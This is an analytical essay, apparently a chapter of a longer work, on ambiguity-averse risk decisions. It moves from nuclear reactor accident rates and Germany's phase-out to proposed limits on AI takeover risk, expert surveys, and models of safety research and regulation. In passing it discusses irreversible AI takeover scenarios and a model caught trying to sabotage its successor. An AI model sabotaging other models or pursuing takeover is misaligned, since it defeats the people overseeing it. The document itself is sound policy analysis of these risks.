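A country that closes a nuclear reactor still needs electricity, and the plants that supply it instead may do more harm than the reactor would have done. The chance of a reactor accident is also in dispute, as the chance of losing a Shuttle was, although this time the engineers have the low figure. (Calculations without a named source are the author's own.)

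### One accident every 25 years, or every 2,500

Engineers estimate accident rates with probabilistic safety assessments, which the American nuclear industry began using in 1975. They list the faults that could start an accident, trace what else would have to fail for each fault to become serious, and calculate the probability of each sequence. The alternative is to count past accidents and divide by reactor-years, the total years that all reactors have run.

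Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Ambiguity aversion and the expected cost of rare energy disasters*, report that the assessments put the rate of major accidents below one per million reactor-years, while the historical record suggests about one per 10,000. For a world fleet of 400 reactors, their slides on the same work equate the first rate to a major accident every 2,500 years and the second to one every 25 years.

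The assessments probably underestimate the risk. They leave out accident sequences that nobody has thought of, and they assume that operators obey every safety rule and that regulators are independent of the industry. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency cooling system while the electricity grid was down, a combination the plant's designers had not planned for.

The historical rate is probably too high for a new reactor, because the accidents happened in older designs and each one led to stricter safety rules. The rate also depends heavily on what one counts. *Model Uncertainty and the Social Cost of Facing the Nuclear Lottery* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2017) lists estimates from earlier reviews. Counting three accidents worldwide gives a rate of 2.1 in 10,000. Japan's experience alone gives 6.7 in 10,000 if Fukushima is one accident, and 20 in 10,000 if each of the three reactors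 that melted down there counts separately.

For reactors already running, the record is strong evidence against the low rate. In about 14,500 reactor-years of operation, there were two very large releases of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the rate were one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 10,000. The record is more than 2,000 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. But the builder of a new design can reply that those accidents happened in different machines, much as NASA officials dismissed the failures of unmanned rockets.

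### From an event tree to a price per megawatt-hour

Bizet and Lévêque combine the two sources with the alpha-maxmin rule, which gives a weight of α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. They apply it to a new 1,650-megawatt European Pressurised Reactor (EPR).

The analysis starts with an event tree. In any year, the reactor may have no accident, or its core may be damaged. If the core is damaged, the radioactive material may stay mostly inside the plant, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979, or there may be a large release. Each branch needs a cost and a set of probabilities.

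| Accident | Damage | Best case, per year | Worst case, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage without a large release | €2.6 billion | 9 in 10 million | 9 in 10,000 |
| Large release | €180 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The best case comes from the manufacturer's safety assessment and the worst case from the historical record. Bizet and Lévêque use the record as a stand-in for public fears, which nobody had measured. Both cases assume that one in ten core-damage accidents leads to a large release.

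In the worst case, the expected loss per year is

0.0001 × €180 billion + 0.0009 × €2.6 billion ≈ €20.3 million.

The best-case loss is a thousandth of that. A reactor that runs at 85 percent of capacity generates about 12.3 million megawatt-hours a year, so the cost in euros per megawatt-hour is

C(α) = 1.65α + 0.00165(1 − α).

The most pessimistic decision-maker, with α = 1, puts the cost at €1.65, and one with α = ½ puts it at €0.83. The best-case cost is so small that it hardly affects the answer.

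An accident could also drive away tourists and buyers of the country's food. France's nuclear safety institute estimated these macroeconomic losses, and including them raises the damage to €361 billion for a large release and €52 billion for core damage alone. The worst-case cost becomes €6.74 per megawatt-hour. More than half of this now comes from accidents without a large release, so the figure depends on how much a frightening but contained accident would hurt the economy. Bizet and Lévêque warn that the figure reflects France's reliance on tourism and agriculture and may not apply elsewhere.

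Their 2017 paper uses the smooth model instead. It estimates what each of 65 million people would pay to avoid the risk from one reactor, assuming a major accident causes €354.5 billion in damage. The abstract gives a total of €1.5 per megawatt-hour, but the results in the paper range from €1.8 to €2.3, depending on how risk-averse people are. Uncertainty about the accident rate adds less than a hundredth of a cent.

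The smooth rule made an enormous difference in the earlier example of the operator with two experts, where one decision-maker bore the whole loss. Here, even someone who lives near the reactor and would have to move expects to lose only about €50 a year at the higher accident rate, which is too small a share of their wealth for the curve in the smooth model to matter. If people follow the maxmin rule instead, the cost doubles to €3.6. How much ambiguity aversion adds therefore depends on the rule and, under the smooth rule, also on how many people share the loss.

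Bizet and Lévêque disclose that EDF finances the research programme behind this work. EDF is the electricity company that runs France's reactors, so it benefits from a low estimate. The calculation is simple enough for anyone to repeat with other inputs, and the damage figure is the input that most needs checking.

### When closing a reactor would pay

Electricity from a new reactor costs about €90 per megawatt-hour, according to the International Energy Agency estimates that Bizet and Lévêque use, and electricity from most other new plants costs between €50 and €150. Adding €1.7 or even €7 to the reactor's cost per megawatt-hour would rarely change which plant a country should build.

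The owner of an existing reactor has already paid for it, so the accident cost has to be compared with the price of electricity minus the cost of running the reactor. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, give a German wholesale price of $41.80 in 2017 and a running cost of about $10. The difference is about $32, or €28 at that year's exchange rate. Suppose for now that a closed reactor's output is simply lost. Closing it then pays if

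C(α) > 28.

Even putting all the weight on the worst case (α = 1) is not enough, because C(1) is only 1.65, or 6.74 with the macroeconomic losses included.

Even with all the weight on the worst case, closing the reactor is worth the cost only if a large release would cost more than about €3.4 trillion, 19 times the estimate in the table. Bizet and Lévêque list 14 published estimates, ranging from €63 billion to €11.6 trillion, and three are that high. At the highest estimate, a weight of about 30 percent on the worst case is enough to justify closure.

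The method treats the damage as known and only the accident rate as uncertain, a serious gap that Bizet and Lévêque acknowledge. An operator who follows the maxmin rule and treats every published damage estimate as plausible would put the accident cost at about €95 per megawatt-hour and close the reactor, provided that nothing harmful replaced it.

The estimated cost also rises steeply when it takes into account who bears the harm. A major accident would force about 500,000 people to leave their homes. Bizet and Lévêque also test an egalitarian rule, which values the risk as if all 65 million people in the country lived beside the plant. Under this rule, each person should be willing to give up €52.3 a year to avoid the risk from one reactor, which comes to €340 per megawatt-hour. Almost all of this figure comes from the egalitarian assumption rather than from ambiguity, so it is better understood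 as an argument for protecting and compensating the neighbours than as an estimate of the total harm.

### One reactor or the whole fleet

At the historical rate, a single reactor has a 0.4 percent chance of a major accident in 40 years, and a fleet of 58, the number France had, has a 21 percent chance. As in the comparison between one Shuttle launch and the whole programme, the higher chance need not change the decision, because the fleet also produces 58 times as much electricity. If the reactors are alike and do not affect each other, the cost per megawatt-hour under the maxmin and alpha-maxmin rules is the same for one reactor as for 58, so both cases lead to the same decision.

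An accident at one reactor may force the owners of the rest to upgrade or close them. The French institute put this cost at €90 billion for France, or about €1.6 billion for each remaining reactor. That adds about €0.74 per megawatt-hour to the worst-case cost of running each reactor in a fleet of 58. Closing the others would cost more. If an accident shut 57 reactors of this size 20 years early, and each made a profit of €28 per megawatt-hour, their owners would lose about €390 billion in earnings. That would add about €3.2 per megawatt-hour instead.

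Reactors also differ in risk. If a tenth of them carry half the total risk, their worst-case accident cost is about €8.3 per megawatt-hour, five times the average, while the cost for the others is below €1. An operator that looked only at the fleet average would miss this difference, so it should decide reactor by reactor which ones to close first.

How fast to close reactors is a decision about the whole fleet. Plants with spare capacity may easily cover the loss of one reactor, but if eight close at once, the country may have to burn much more coal.

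### Germany after Fukushima

Before 2011, Germany's 17 nuclear reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity. A government elected in 1998 had planned to close them all by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident began on March 11, 2011, about 250,000 Germans joined protests against nuclear power. The government took eight older reactors offline almost immediately, and by May it had decided to keep them closed and shut the other nine by 2022. The last closed in April 2023.

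An accident in Japan changed what people believed about German reactors, and perhaps what politicians could defend, even though the reactors were the same as before.

To find out what replaced the lost electricity, Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants from 2010 to 2017. The model predicted each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions, and they ran it with and without the closures. On average, the closures removed 53 million megawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard-coal plants replaced more than half of this, and gas, lignite and imports replaced most of the rest.

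Their 2020 working paper put the cost at about $12.2 billion a year:

| Effect of the closures | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from local air pollution | $8.7 billion |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | $1.8 billion |
| Higher operating and import costs | $1.6 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Nuclear accidents and waste avoided | −$0.2 billion |

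The air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The last line values accidents and waste at $3 per megawatt-hour. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a Toulouse School of Economics commentary on the study, notes that this gain depends on the accident probability chosen and on what happens to people living near the damaged plant.

In the published version, from 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the social cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

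The estimate depends on several choices, some of which Jarvis and colleagues tested in 2020. They valued a life at $7.9 million, and using $3 million instead cut the total from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion. If the closures also led Germany to build more wind and solar power, the total was $10.4 billion. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of deaths at $4.3 billion. Jarvis and colleagues call the two results consistent, although one is half the other. They prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants and accounts better for how pollution spreads.

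The climate cost is also uncertain. The European Union caps total emissions from power plants and heavy industry, so extra emissions in Germany may have meant fewer elsewhere. None of these corrections turns the cost into a gain. Even if the value of avoided accidents and waste were ten times higher, at $30 per megawatt-hour, it would total only $2 billion a year.

Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the policy brought closure forward by ten years, and spread a total cost of about $250 billion over 21 years. Fukushima cost at most about $750 billion, so the closures would break even if they had a one-in-three chance of preventing an accident of that size. If each of the 17 reactors lost ten years, the accident rate would have to be about 1 in 500 reactor-years, 20 times the historical rate.

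With the published costs, the break-even rate falls to between about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 670. That is still 6 to 15 times the historical rate for the world, but Japan's record alone gives a rate of 1 in 1,500, even if Fukushima counts as one accident. Someone who expected German reactors to have accidents as often as Japanese ones could defend the closures at the lower end of the range. That case would be hard to make, because Germany is far less exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis than Japan.

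In a 2015 survey, more than 81 percent of Germans supported the closures. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people notice the danger of a reactor accident more than deaths from air pollution, because nobody can trace a particular death to a particular chimney. The four companies that owned the nuclear plants had mixed incentives. The closures reduced the operating profit of their nuclear plants by about $1.6 billion a year, but their coal and gas plants earned more.

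### When the replacement has a risk of its own

A cautious decision-maker who looks only at the reactor's worst case will repeat Germany's decision, which may have been a mistake. Bizet and Lévêque define their index for every option, so the decision-maker should calculate it for both the reactor and the coal plant.

As before, b is the benefit per period, now after running costs, and L is the loss from a failure. The experts' estimates of its hazard run from a lowest value of h₋ to a highest of h₊. Write K for keeping the old system and R for replacing it. Under the maxmin rule, the operator keeps the old system if

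b_K − L_K h₊_K > b_R − L_R h₊_R.

A common error is to use the highest hazard estimate for the old system but the best guess for its replacement. This unfairly favors the replacement by an amount equal to the replacement's loss multiplied by the difference between its highest and best-guess hazard estimates.

The alpha-maxmin rule shows more generally what ambiguity aversion does. The value of either option is

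V = b − L h₋ − αL(h₊ − h₋).

As α rises, each option loses value in proportion to L(h₊ − h₋), the spread between its lowest and highest expected losses. More ambiguity aversion therefore favours the option with the smaller spread. For the coal plant's owner, that was the sale, because its price was known. If experts disagree more about the replacement than about the old system, more aversion favours keeping the old system.

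For Germany, dividing the published range of costs by the lost output gives these figures in euros per megawatt-hour:

| Option | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reactors, counting accidents and macroeconomic losses | 0.01 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Close them and rely mostly on fossil fuels and imports | 56 | 150 | 94 |

The comparison is rough, because the second row reflects disputes about pollution and the value of a life as well as about probabilities. But the gap is wide enough that large errors would not reverse it. Keeping the reactors is better at every α, and ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for keeping them. Even the highest published damage estimate raises their worst-case cost only to €95, still below €150.

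Combining that damage estimate with the highest accident rate from Japan reverses this conclusion, giving a cost of about €1,900 per megawatt-hour. As with the composite machine earlier, the combination should count only if somebody finds it plausible.

The result would also be different if wind or solar plants could fully replace the reactors, because experts disagree much less about how many people those plants harm. A country that wants to close its reactors out of caution therefore has a good reason to build the replacement first.

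The operator of an AI system faces the same comparison if it plans to switch to a newer model. Suppose the old system earns 1 unit a month, and experts put its hazard between 0.01 and 0.15 percent. The new one earns 1.2 units, but because it has no record, estimates of its hazard range from 0.001 to 0.2 percent. A catastrophe costs 500 units with either system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
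| Value at the lowest hazard | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Average of the two values | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Value at the highest hazard | 0.25 | 0.20 |

An operator who averages the estimates switches to the new system. An operator who tries to be careful by comparing the old system's worst case, 0.25, with the new system's average, 0.70, also switches. An operator who applies the maxmin rule to both systems keeps the old one, as does any operator with an α above about 83 percent. If tests brought the highest hazard estimate for the new system below 0.19 percent, the maxmin operator would switch too.

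If the operator withdraws its system without offering another, its customers may switch to a competitor's. The operator's accounts will not include the harm done by the competitor's system, just as the German nuclear plants' accounts did not include deaths from coal smoke. A regulator deciding whether to order the withdrawal should count that harm.

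## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe and a proposed monthly limit

Rocket engineers and nuclear engineers could at least count earlier failures when they disagreed. Nobody has yet seen an AI system cause the kind of catastrophe that worries experts most, so they have to rely on judgment, and their judgments range from no risk to near certainty. One proposal would nevertheless turn such judgments into a monthly limit that every leading AI company must meet. (Calculations without a named source are the author's own.)

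### What the experts answered

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

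A government that used the mean would therefore plan for three times as much risk as one that used the median. A geometric pool of the answers is undefined because some researchers said 0 percent and others said 100 percent.

Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models. Their answers agreed much more closely, with a median of 10 percent and the middle 90 percent of answers falling between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have published, and about 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An operator that consulted ten such models would get much the same opinion from each.

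In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The participants included superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and specialists in the threats. Kauk notes that the two groups' estimates differed about tenfold. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out in *Robust Technology Regulation* that the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates for the worst risks from AI were about 100-fold apart. The operator's two experts in the first section differ by the same ratio.

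Discussion can remove some disagreements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. This process can resolve a disagreement caused only by one expert misreading a definition. But discussion cannot supply missing evidence, which accumulates very slowly. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent a century and another at 0.05 percent, both at a constant rate. Ten years without an extinction should shift the odds of which forecaster is right by only half a percent. Even after months of discussion and a decade of observation, their estimates could reasonably remain about 100-fold apart.

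The Delphi study asked 272 participants, over three rounds in late 2025, to estimate the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

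These percentages cannot be combined into one overall figure without knowing how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 percent. If they all described the same few events, it could be as low as 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in two of them. They also say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

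### Why none of this is a failure rate

An operator deciding whether to retire its system needs an estimate of the monthly chance that the system will cause a catastrophe, but none of the surveys provides one.

The researchers' question had no time limit, so the monthly rate depends on the period assumed. A 5 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is 0.043 percent a month, but over a century it is 0.0043 percent a month. The Delphi study's estimate of 21.5 percent over five years comes to about 0.4 percent a month, but it covers every AI system in the world, including systems that nobody has built yet. If one operator's system accounts for a hundredth of that danger, its share is about 0.004 percent a month, though nobody has measured how much of the danger each system accounts for.

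The studies also count different events as catastrophes. A financial crash that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify in the Delphi study but not in the researchers' survey.

An operator could also misuse a low estimate. A researcher may say 1 percent because she expects operators to withdraw dangerous systems in time. If an operator cites her estimate as a reason to keep its system running, it undermines the assumption she based it on. Before using any such estimate, the operator should ask what the expert assumed operators would do.

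### A limit of 1 percent a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four ways for the US government to slow the development of the most capable AI systems. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving them. Another would require companies to use at least, say, 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A third would let companies use an AI model to help with AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

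The fourth proposal would limit the danger directly. Independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and might require that average to stay below 1 percent a month.

The AI Futures Project gives an example using numbers about which it says it is highly uncertain. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all programming to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. The proposed regime might cut that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the average risk in this example would be roughly 1 percent per company per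 month.

A 75 percent risk over 18 months corresponds to an average hazard of

−ln(1 − 0.75)/18 ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percent a month, which is about 2.6 percent for each company. The limit would therefore cut the average hazard by about 60 percent.

Three companies that each ran exactly at the limit would have a 42 percent chance of causing a takeover within 18 months. If they took 30 months to reach the same capabilities, the chance would be 60 percent, because the rule limits the danger in each month but not the number of months.

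This limit is much looser than those in other industries. The AI Futures Project itself compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. One percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or 14,000 times as high. Every month, a company at the limit would take the same risk that NASA's engineers estimated for a single Shuttle launch, with far more at stake than the lives of one crew.

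The argument for such a high limit is that the alternative may be worse, which is also the argument for keeping Germany's reactors. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up. It therefore sets the limit at what the United States could achieve alone, and would adjust it if China also regulated. It also thinks even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to achieve when AI is changing so fast.

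But the limit restrains companies only if the assessors are about as worried as its designers. Someone who thought the 18 months carried a 5 percent risk would put the average hazard at about 0.1 percent per company per month, a tenth of the limit, and every company could continue at full speed. The average hazard exceeds the limit only if an assessor puts the total risk above about 42 percent. In the most dangerous months, the hazard could exceed the limit at a lower total, but whether the limit had any effect would still depend on which expert's estimate was used.

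### Three assessors and four verdicts

Suppose three assessors examine a company and estimate its risk for the coming month at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent.

| How the regulator combines the estimates | Result | Within the 1 percent limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | yes |
| Geometric pool | 0.64% | yes |
| Mean (linear pool) | 1.87% | no |
| Maximum (maxmin rule) | 5% | no |

The AI Futures Project chose a weighted average, so the company fails if the three assessors have equal weights. It would pass if the most worried assessor had a weight below about 15 percent and the other two shared the rest equally.

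As with the operator's two experts, the mean suits a regulator that cares about expected losses. It also gives the company a better incentive. Under the mean, the company can pass by addressing the third assessor's concerns, since lowering that estimate from 5 to 2.4 percent is enough. Fully resolving the other two assessors' concerns would still leave the mean too high, at 1.67 percent. Under the median, the company gains nothing by addressing the third assessor's concerns, even if that assessor puts the risk at 90 percent.

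The median is harder for a single assessor to manipulate than the mean. Suppose the third assessor believes the risk is 1.5 percent and reports that figure. The mean is then 0.7 percent and the company passes. If the assessor wanted to stop the company, they could do so by reporting more than 2.4 percent. Companies can also manipulate the mean if they influence who sits on the panel. Adding three assessors who say 0.1 percent would lower the original panel's mean from 1.87 to 0.98 percent.

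A regulator should therefore choose the assessors, their weights and the method of combining their estimates before anyone sees those estimates. Experts seem to want several parties involved in such choices. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

The assessors would also need to agree on which event counts as a takeover, because, as the AI Futures Project points out, an AI takeover could happen in many steps. An assessor who counts from the day a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre could report a much higher monthly chance than one who has identical beliefs but counts from the death of a billion people. By the later event, governments might have long since lost the power to intervene.

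The AI Futures Project concedes several other weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe. A government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a rule about computing power. A monthly estimate may also miss slower dangers, such as a rival stealing the model, and gives companies little reason to fund research whose benefits come years later. However, the rule rewards safety measures other than delay. A company that caught its model trying to sabotage the next one could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the saboteur, but this would not count in its favour under a rule about computing power.

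### The danger of a model and the danger of the next one

State hazard is the danger a company adds each month it runs a system of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger it adds each time it creates a more capable system, whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

| Decision | State hazard of the current model | Step hazard |
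|---|---|---|
| Pause development, keep the model running | continues | none during the pause |
| Retire the model, keep developing | ends | continues |
| Do both | ends | none during the pause |

Suppose a company's current model has a state hazard of 0.2 percent a month, and each upgrade adds a one-off step hazard of 2 percent. With an upgrade every four months, the hazard averages 0.7 percent a month, which is below the proposed limit, but it rises to 2.2 percent in the month of an upgrade. A regulator that checks each month separately would block the upgrade, while one that checks the yearly average would allow it.

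If the company stops upgrading for six months but keeps serving customers, the model in use still adds 1.2 percentage points of hazard. The postponed upgrades will be just as dangerous later unless the company learns something in the meantime. Retiring the model ends its state hazard, provided nobody else has a copy. If customers switch to an older model, that model's state hazard replaces it.

Step hazard can also make it safer to replace a system less often. The ageing machine was safest when new, so frequent replacement kept its hazard low. But if every upgrade has a step hazard of 2 percent and the state hazard stays at 0.2 percent a month, the total hazard is 8.4 percent a year with an upgrade every four months and 4.4 percent with one upgrade a year.

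Gan gives a simple test of whether pausing development for a short time reduces the total danger. Let A be all the hazard still to come, m the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the current model's state hazard for the month. If the company resumes the same path afterwards, a pause helps when

m × A > w.

If the future hazard totals 10 percent and the current model's hazard is 0.2 percent a month, a month's pause is worthwhile only if the research done during it removes more than 2 percent of the future hazard. As models become more capable, the current model's monthly hazard rises and the future hazard falls, so a pause early in development is usually worth more than a late one. In Gan's main scenario, which lasts 18 months, a month's pause with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile after 15.9 months.

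If a company also takes its current model out of use, w falls to zero, and any useful research then makes the pause worthwhile. However, customers lose the service, and the company may learn less. Gan assumes that half of a company's usual safety progress needs no dedicated computing power and comes from sources such as studying models already in use.

### How much safety research a limit needs

Gan, an economist, asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly danger and a limit on delay. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model. The hazard at any time is

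[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e⁻ˢ.

Here F is the capability of the latest model, h(F) is its state hazard per month, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The speed is the capability the company gains per month. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

The main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's example and gives the regulator a monthly limit of 4.92 percent for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. Each level of capability may arrive at most 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't have time to overtake.

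The final model is extremely dangerous without safety research, with a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard rate can be higher than 1. At this rate, the world would have about a 6 percent chance of getting through a month.) Gan finds the minimum safety knowledge in three steps:

1. The final model's hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so S must reach at least ln 57, or 4.05.
2. If the company uses all its computing power for safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
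3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 more, so there are 30 months available. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

The general formula for the minimum time is

T ≥ ln(h/c) / (a × r),

where h is the final model's state hazard, c is the ceiling, r is the fastest rate of learning in the scenario, and a is the true productivity of safety research as a fraction of the assumed one.

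The research time the company needs grows with the logarithm of the final model's hazard, so a dispute about that hazard matters less than if the two were proportional. A true hazard ten times as high would add about ten months of research, whereas safety research that is only a tenth as productive would raise the total from 17 months to 172. A regulator would therefore learn more from asking experts how quickly safety research reduces the danger than from asking them for another estimate of the chance of extinction.

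Because of the logarithm, each halving of the ceiling adds only 2.9 months to the minimum. Lowering the ceiling from 1.6 to 1 percent per company raises the minimum from 17.2 months to 19.3. Matching the aviation limit would raise it to about five years, though the model may not be reliable at a ceiling that low.

The minimum assumes that all computing power goes to safety research the whole time, which would leave none for development. Gan therefore tests a plan that a company could follow. The company does only safety research for the first 12 months, then develops its models on the original schedule, one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the development that would have taken half of its computing power takes only an eighth, and safety research gets the rest.

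This plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the service they would have had over five years, including all service in the first two years. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, another plan needs only 7.5 months of learning and reduces the loss of service to 4.1 percent. If safety research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as assumed, nobody knows whether any plan can meet both promises.

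Gan's regulator reasons like an operator who follows the maxmin rule, because its promises must hold even at the lowest productivity of safety research that it cannot rule out. If it cannot rule out that this research achieves almost nothing, it cannot promise a ceiling below the final model's hazard.

### When a monthly limit raises the total risk

A monthly limit may increase the total danger if safety research is weak. The company has to slow down to stay under the limit, so it spends more months running a dangerous model. Gan simulates a company that slows just enough to comply and moves the freed computing power to safety research. If that research is a quarter as productive as assumed, development finishes 52 months late and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 95 percent.

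That result assumes that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent even though the research is weaker. If Gan instead keeps the dangers of the models fixed, the full-speed risk is 98 percent, and the ceiling raises it by less than one point. At half the assumed productivity, the ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 points if the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, but lowers it by 5.4 points if the dangers of the models stay fixed.

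A company that always complied with the monthly limit could still create a 77 percent chance of catastrophe if its hazard stayed exactly at the limit for all 30 months. Gan points out that a limit on the total hazard would bound that chance directly. A regulator could use the monthly limit to catch sudden dangers and the total limit to stop a company from running near the monthly limit for years.

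Rules about computing power have the opposite weakness. They fix how long development takes, regardless of progress in safety research, but leave the danger uncertain. In the scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, the rule that reserves shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level.

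Gan states that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. The 75 percent risk, the 40 percent risk with regulation, the 18 months, the three companies and the year of permitted delay come from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes, among other things, that computing power doubles every six months and that state hazard equals step hazard at full speed.

Gan infers the productivity of safety research from the 40 percent figure, and nobody has measured it directly. Treating the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start, Gan calculates that each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If regulation would reduce the risk only to 55 percent, refitting the model with the same ceiling raises the minimum research time from 17.2 months to about 25.

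Some conclusions are more sensitive to the inputs than others. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the two productivity thresholds fall from 57 and 69 percent to 50 and 59 percent, but the plan's cost to customers rises from 13 percent to 43 percent. If half of what the company learns early on no longer applies to its later models, the one-year plan works only if research is at least 7 percent more productive than assumed. The thresholds stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk.

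### A speed limit for a company that knows more

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows as much as the company. In practice, the company will usually know more about its own models and may care less about the harm they do to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the best rule in that case in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026).

In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. In each period, the company chooses how far to scale it up and can never scale it back down. Scaling up and the passage of time both reveal information about the danger. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, who does not know what else the company will learn. The company weighs gains more heavily, relative to harms, than society does.

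An adaptive speed limit caps the scale of the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that no tax, subsidy or other cap gives society a better worst-case outcome across everything the company might learn and every preference of this kind it might have. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than choose the scale itself, which the cap achieves. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Because it is keener on the technology than society is, society would also want it to slow down for any danger that makes it do so.

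According to the second theorem, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never leaves the regulator wanting to switch later to a clearly better rule. The regulator will therefore keep to it without outside enforcement, whereas the maxmin operator in the dispute about withdrawal needed someone else to enforce its stopping date.

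The difference arises because the theorems assume that the regulator and the company start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, and that the regulator uses this probability to set the cap. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or exactly how the company weighs gains against harms, but it is certain of the starting probability. This is also the theorems' main limitation here, because a regulator whose three assessors estimate 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent must decide how to combine those estimates before it can calculate any cap.

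Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper shows why a tax alone may not be enough. As long as no disaster happens, the company grows slightly more confident, just enough to justify continuing by its own standards but not by society's. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, this could continue until society's expected loss was enormous. A fixed cap prevents that. The regulator should move the cap only when its own beliefs about safety change, not because a company has grown more confident after another month without a disaster.

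The assumption that nobody can scale a technology back down applies better to knowledge of the technology than to its use. According to the 2024 paper, people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. But a company can often withdraw a model from its customers, and this can completely change which rule is best.

Suppose a model will be useful for ten months and is equally likely to be safe or harmful. It produces a benefit of 2 units a month if it is safe and a loss of 1 unit a month if it is harmful. After one month, everyone will know which it is, whether or not the company releases the model.

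| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 5 |
| Wait a month, then release only if safe | 9 |
| Release now and withdraw if harmful | 9.5 |

In the example, the regulator should allow the release immediately if the company can withdraw the model, and otherwise set the cap at zero for the first month. The example assumes that harm builds up gradually, so that stopping after a month prevents most of it. If the model could cause an irreversible catastrophe in its first month, being able to withdraw it later would help much less. The company also cannot withdraw a model once someone has stolen or published it, so a regulator should allow a faster release only if the company can keep every copy under its control.

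## The pauses and withdrawals of AI models in 2026

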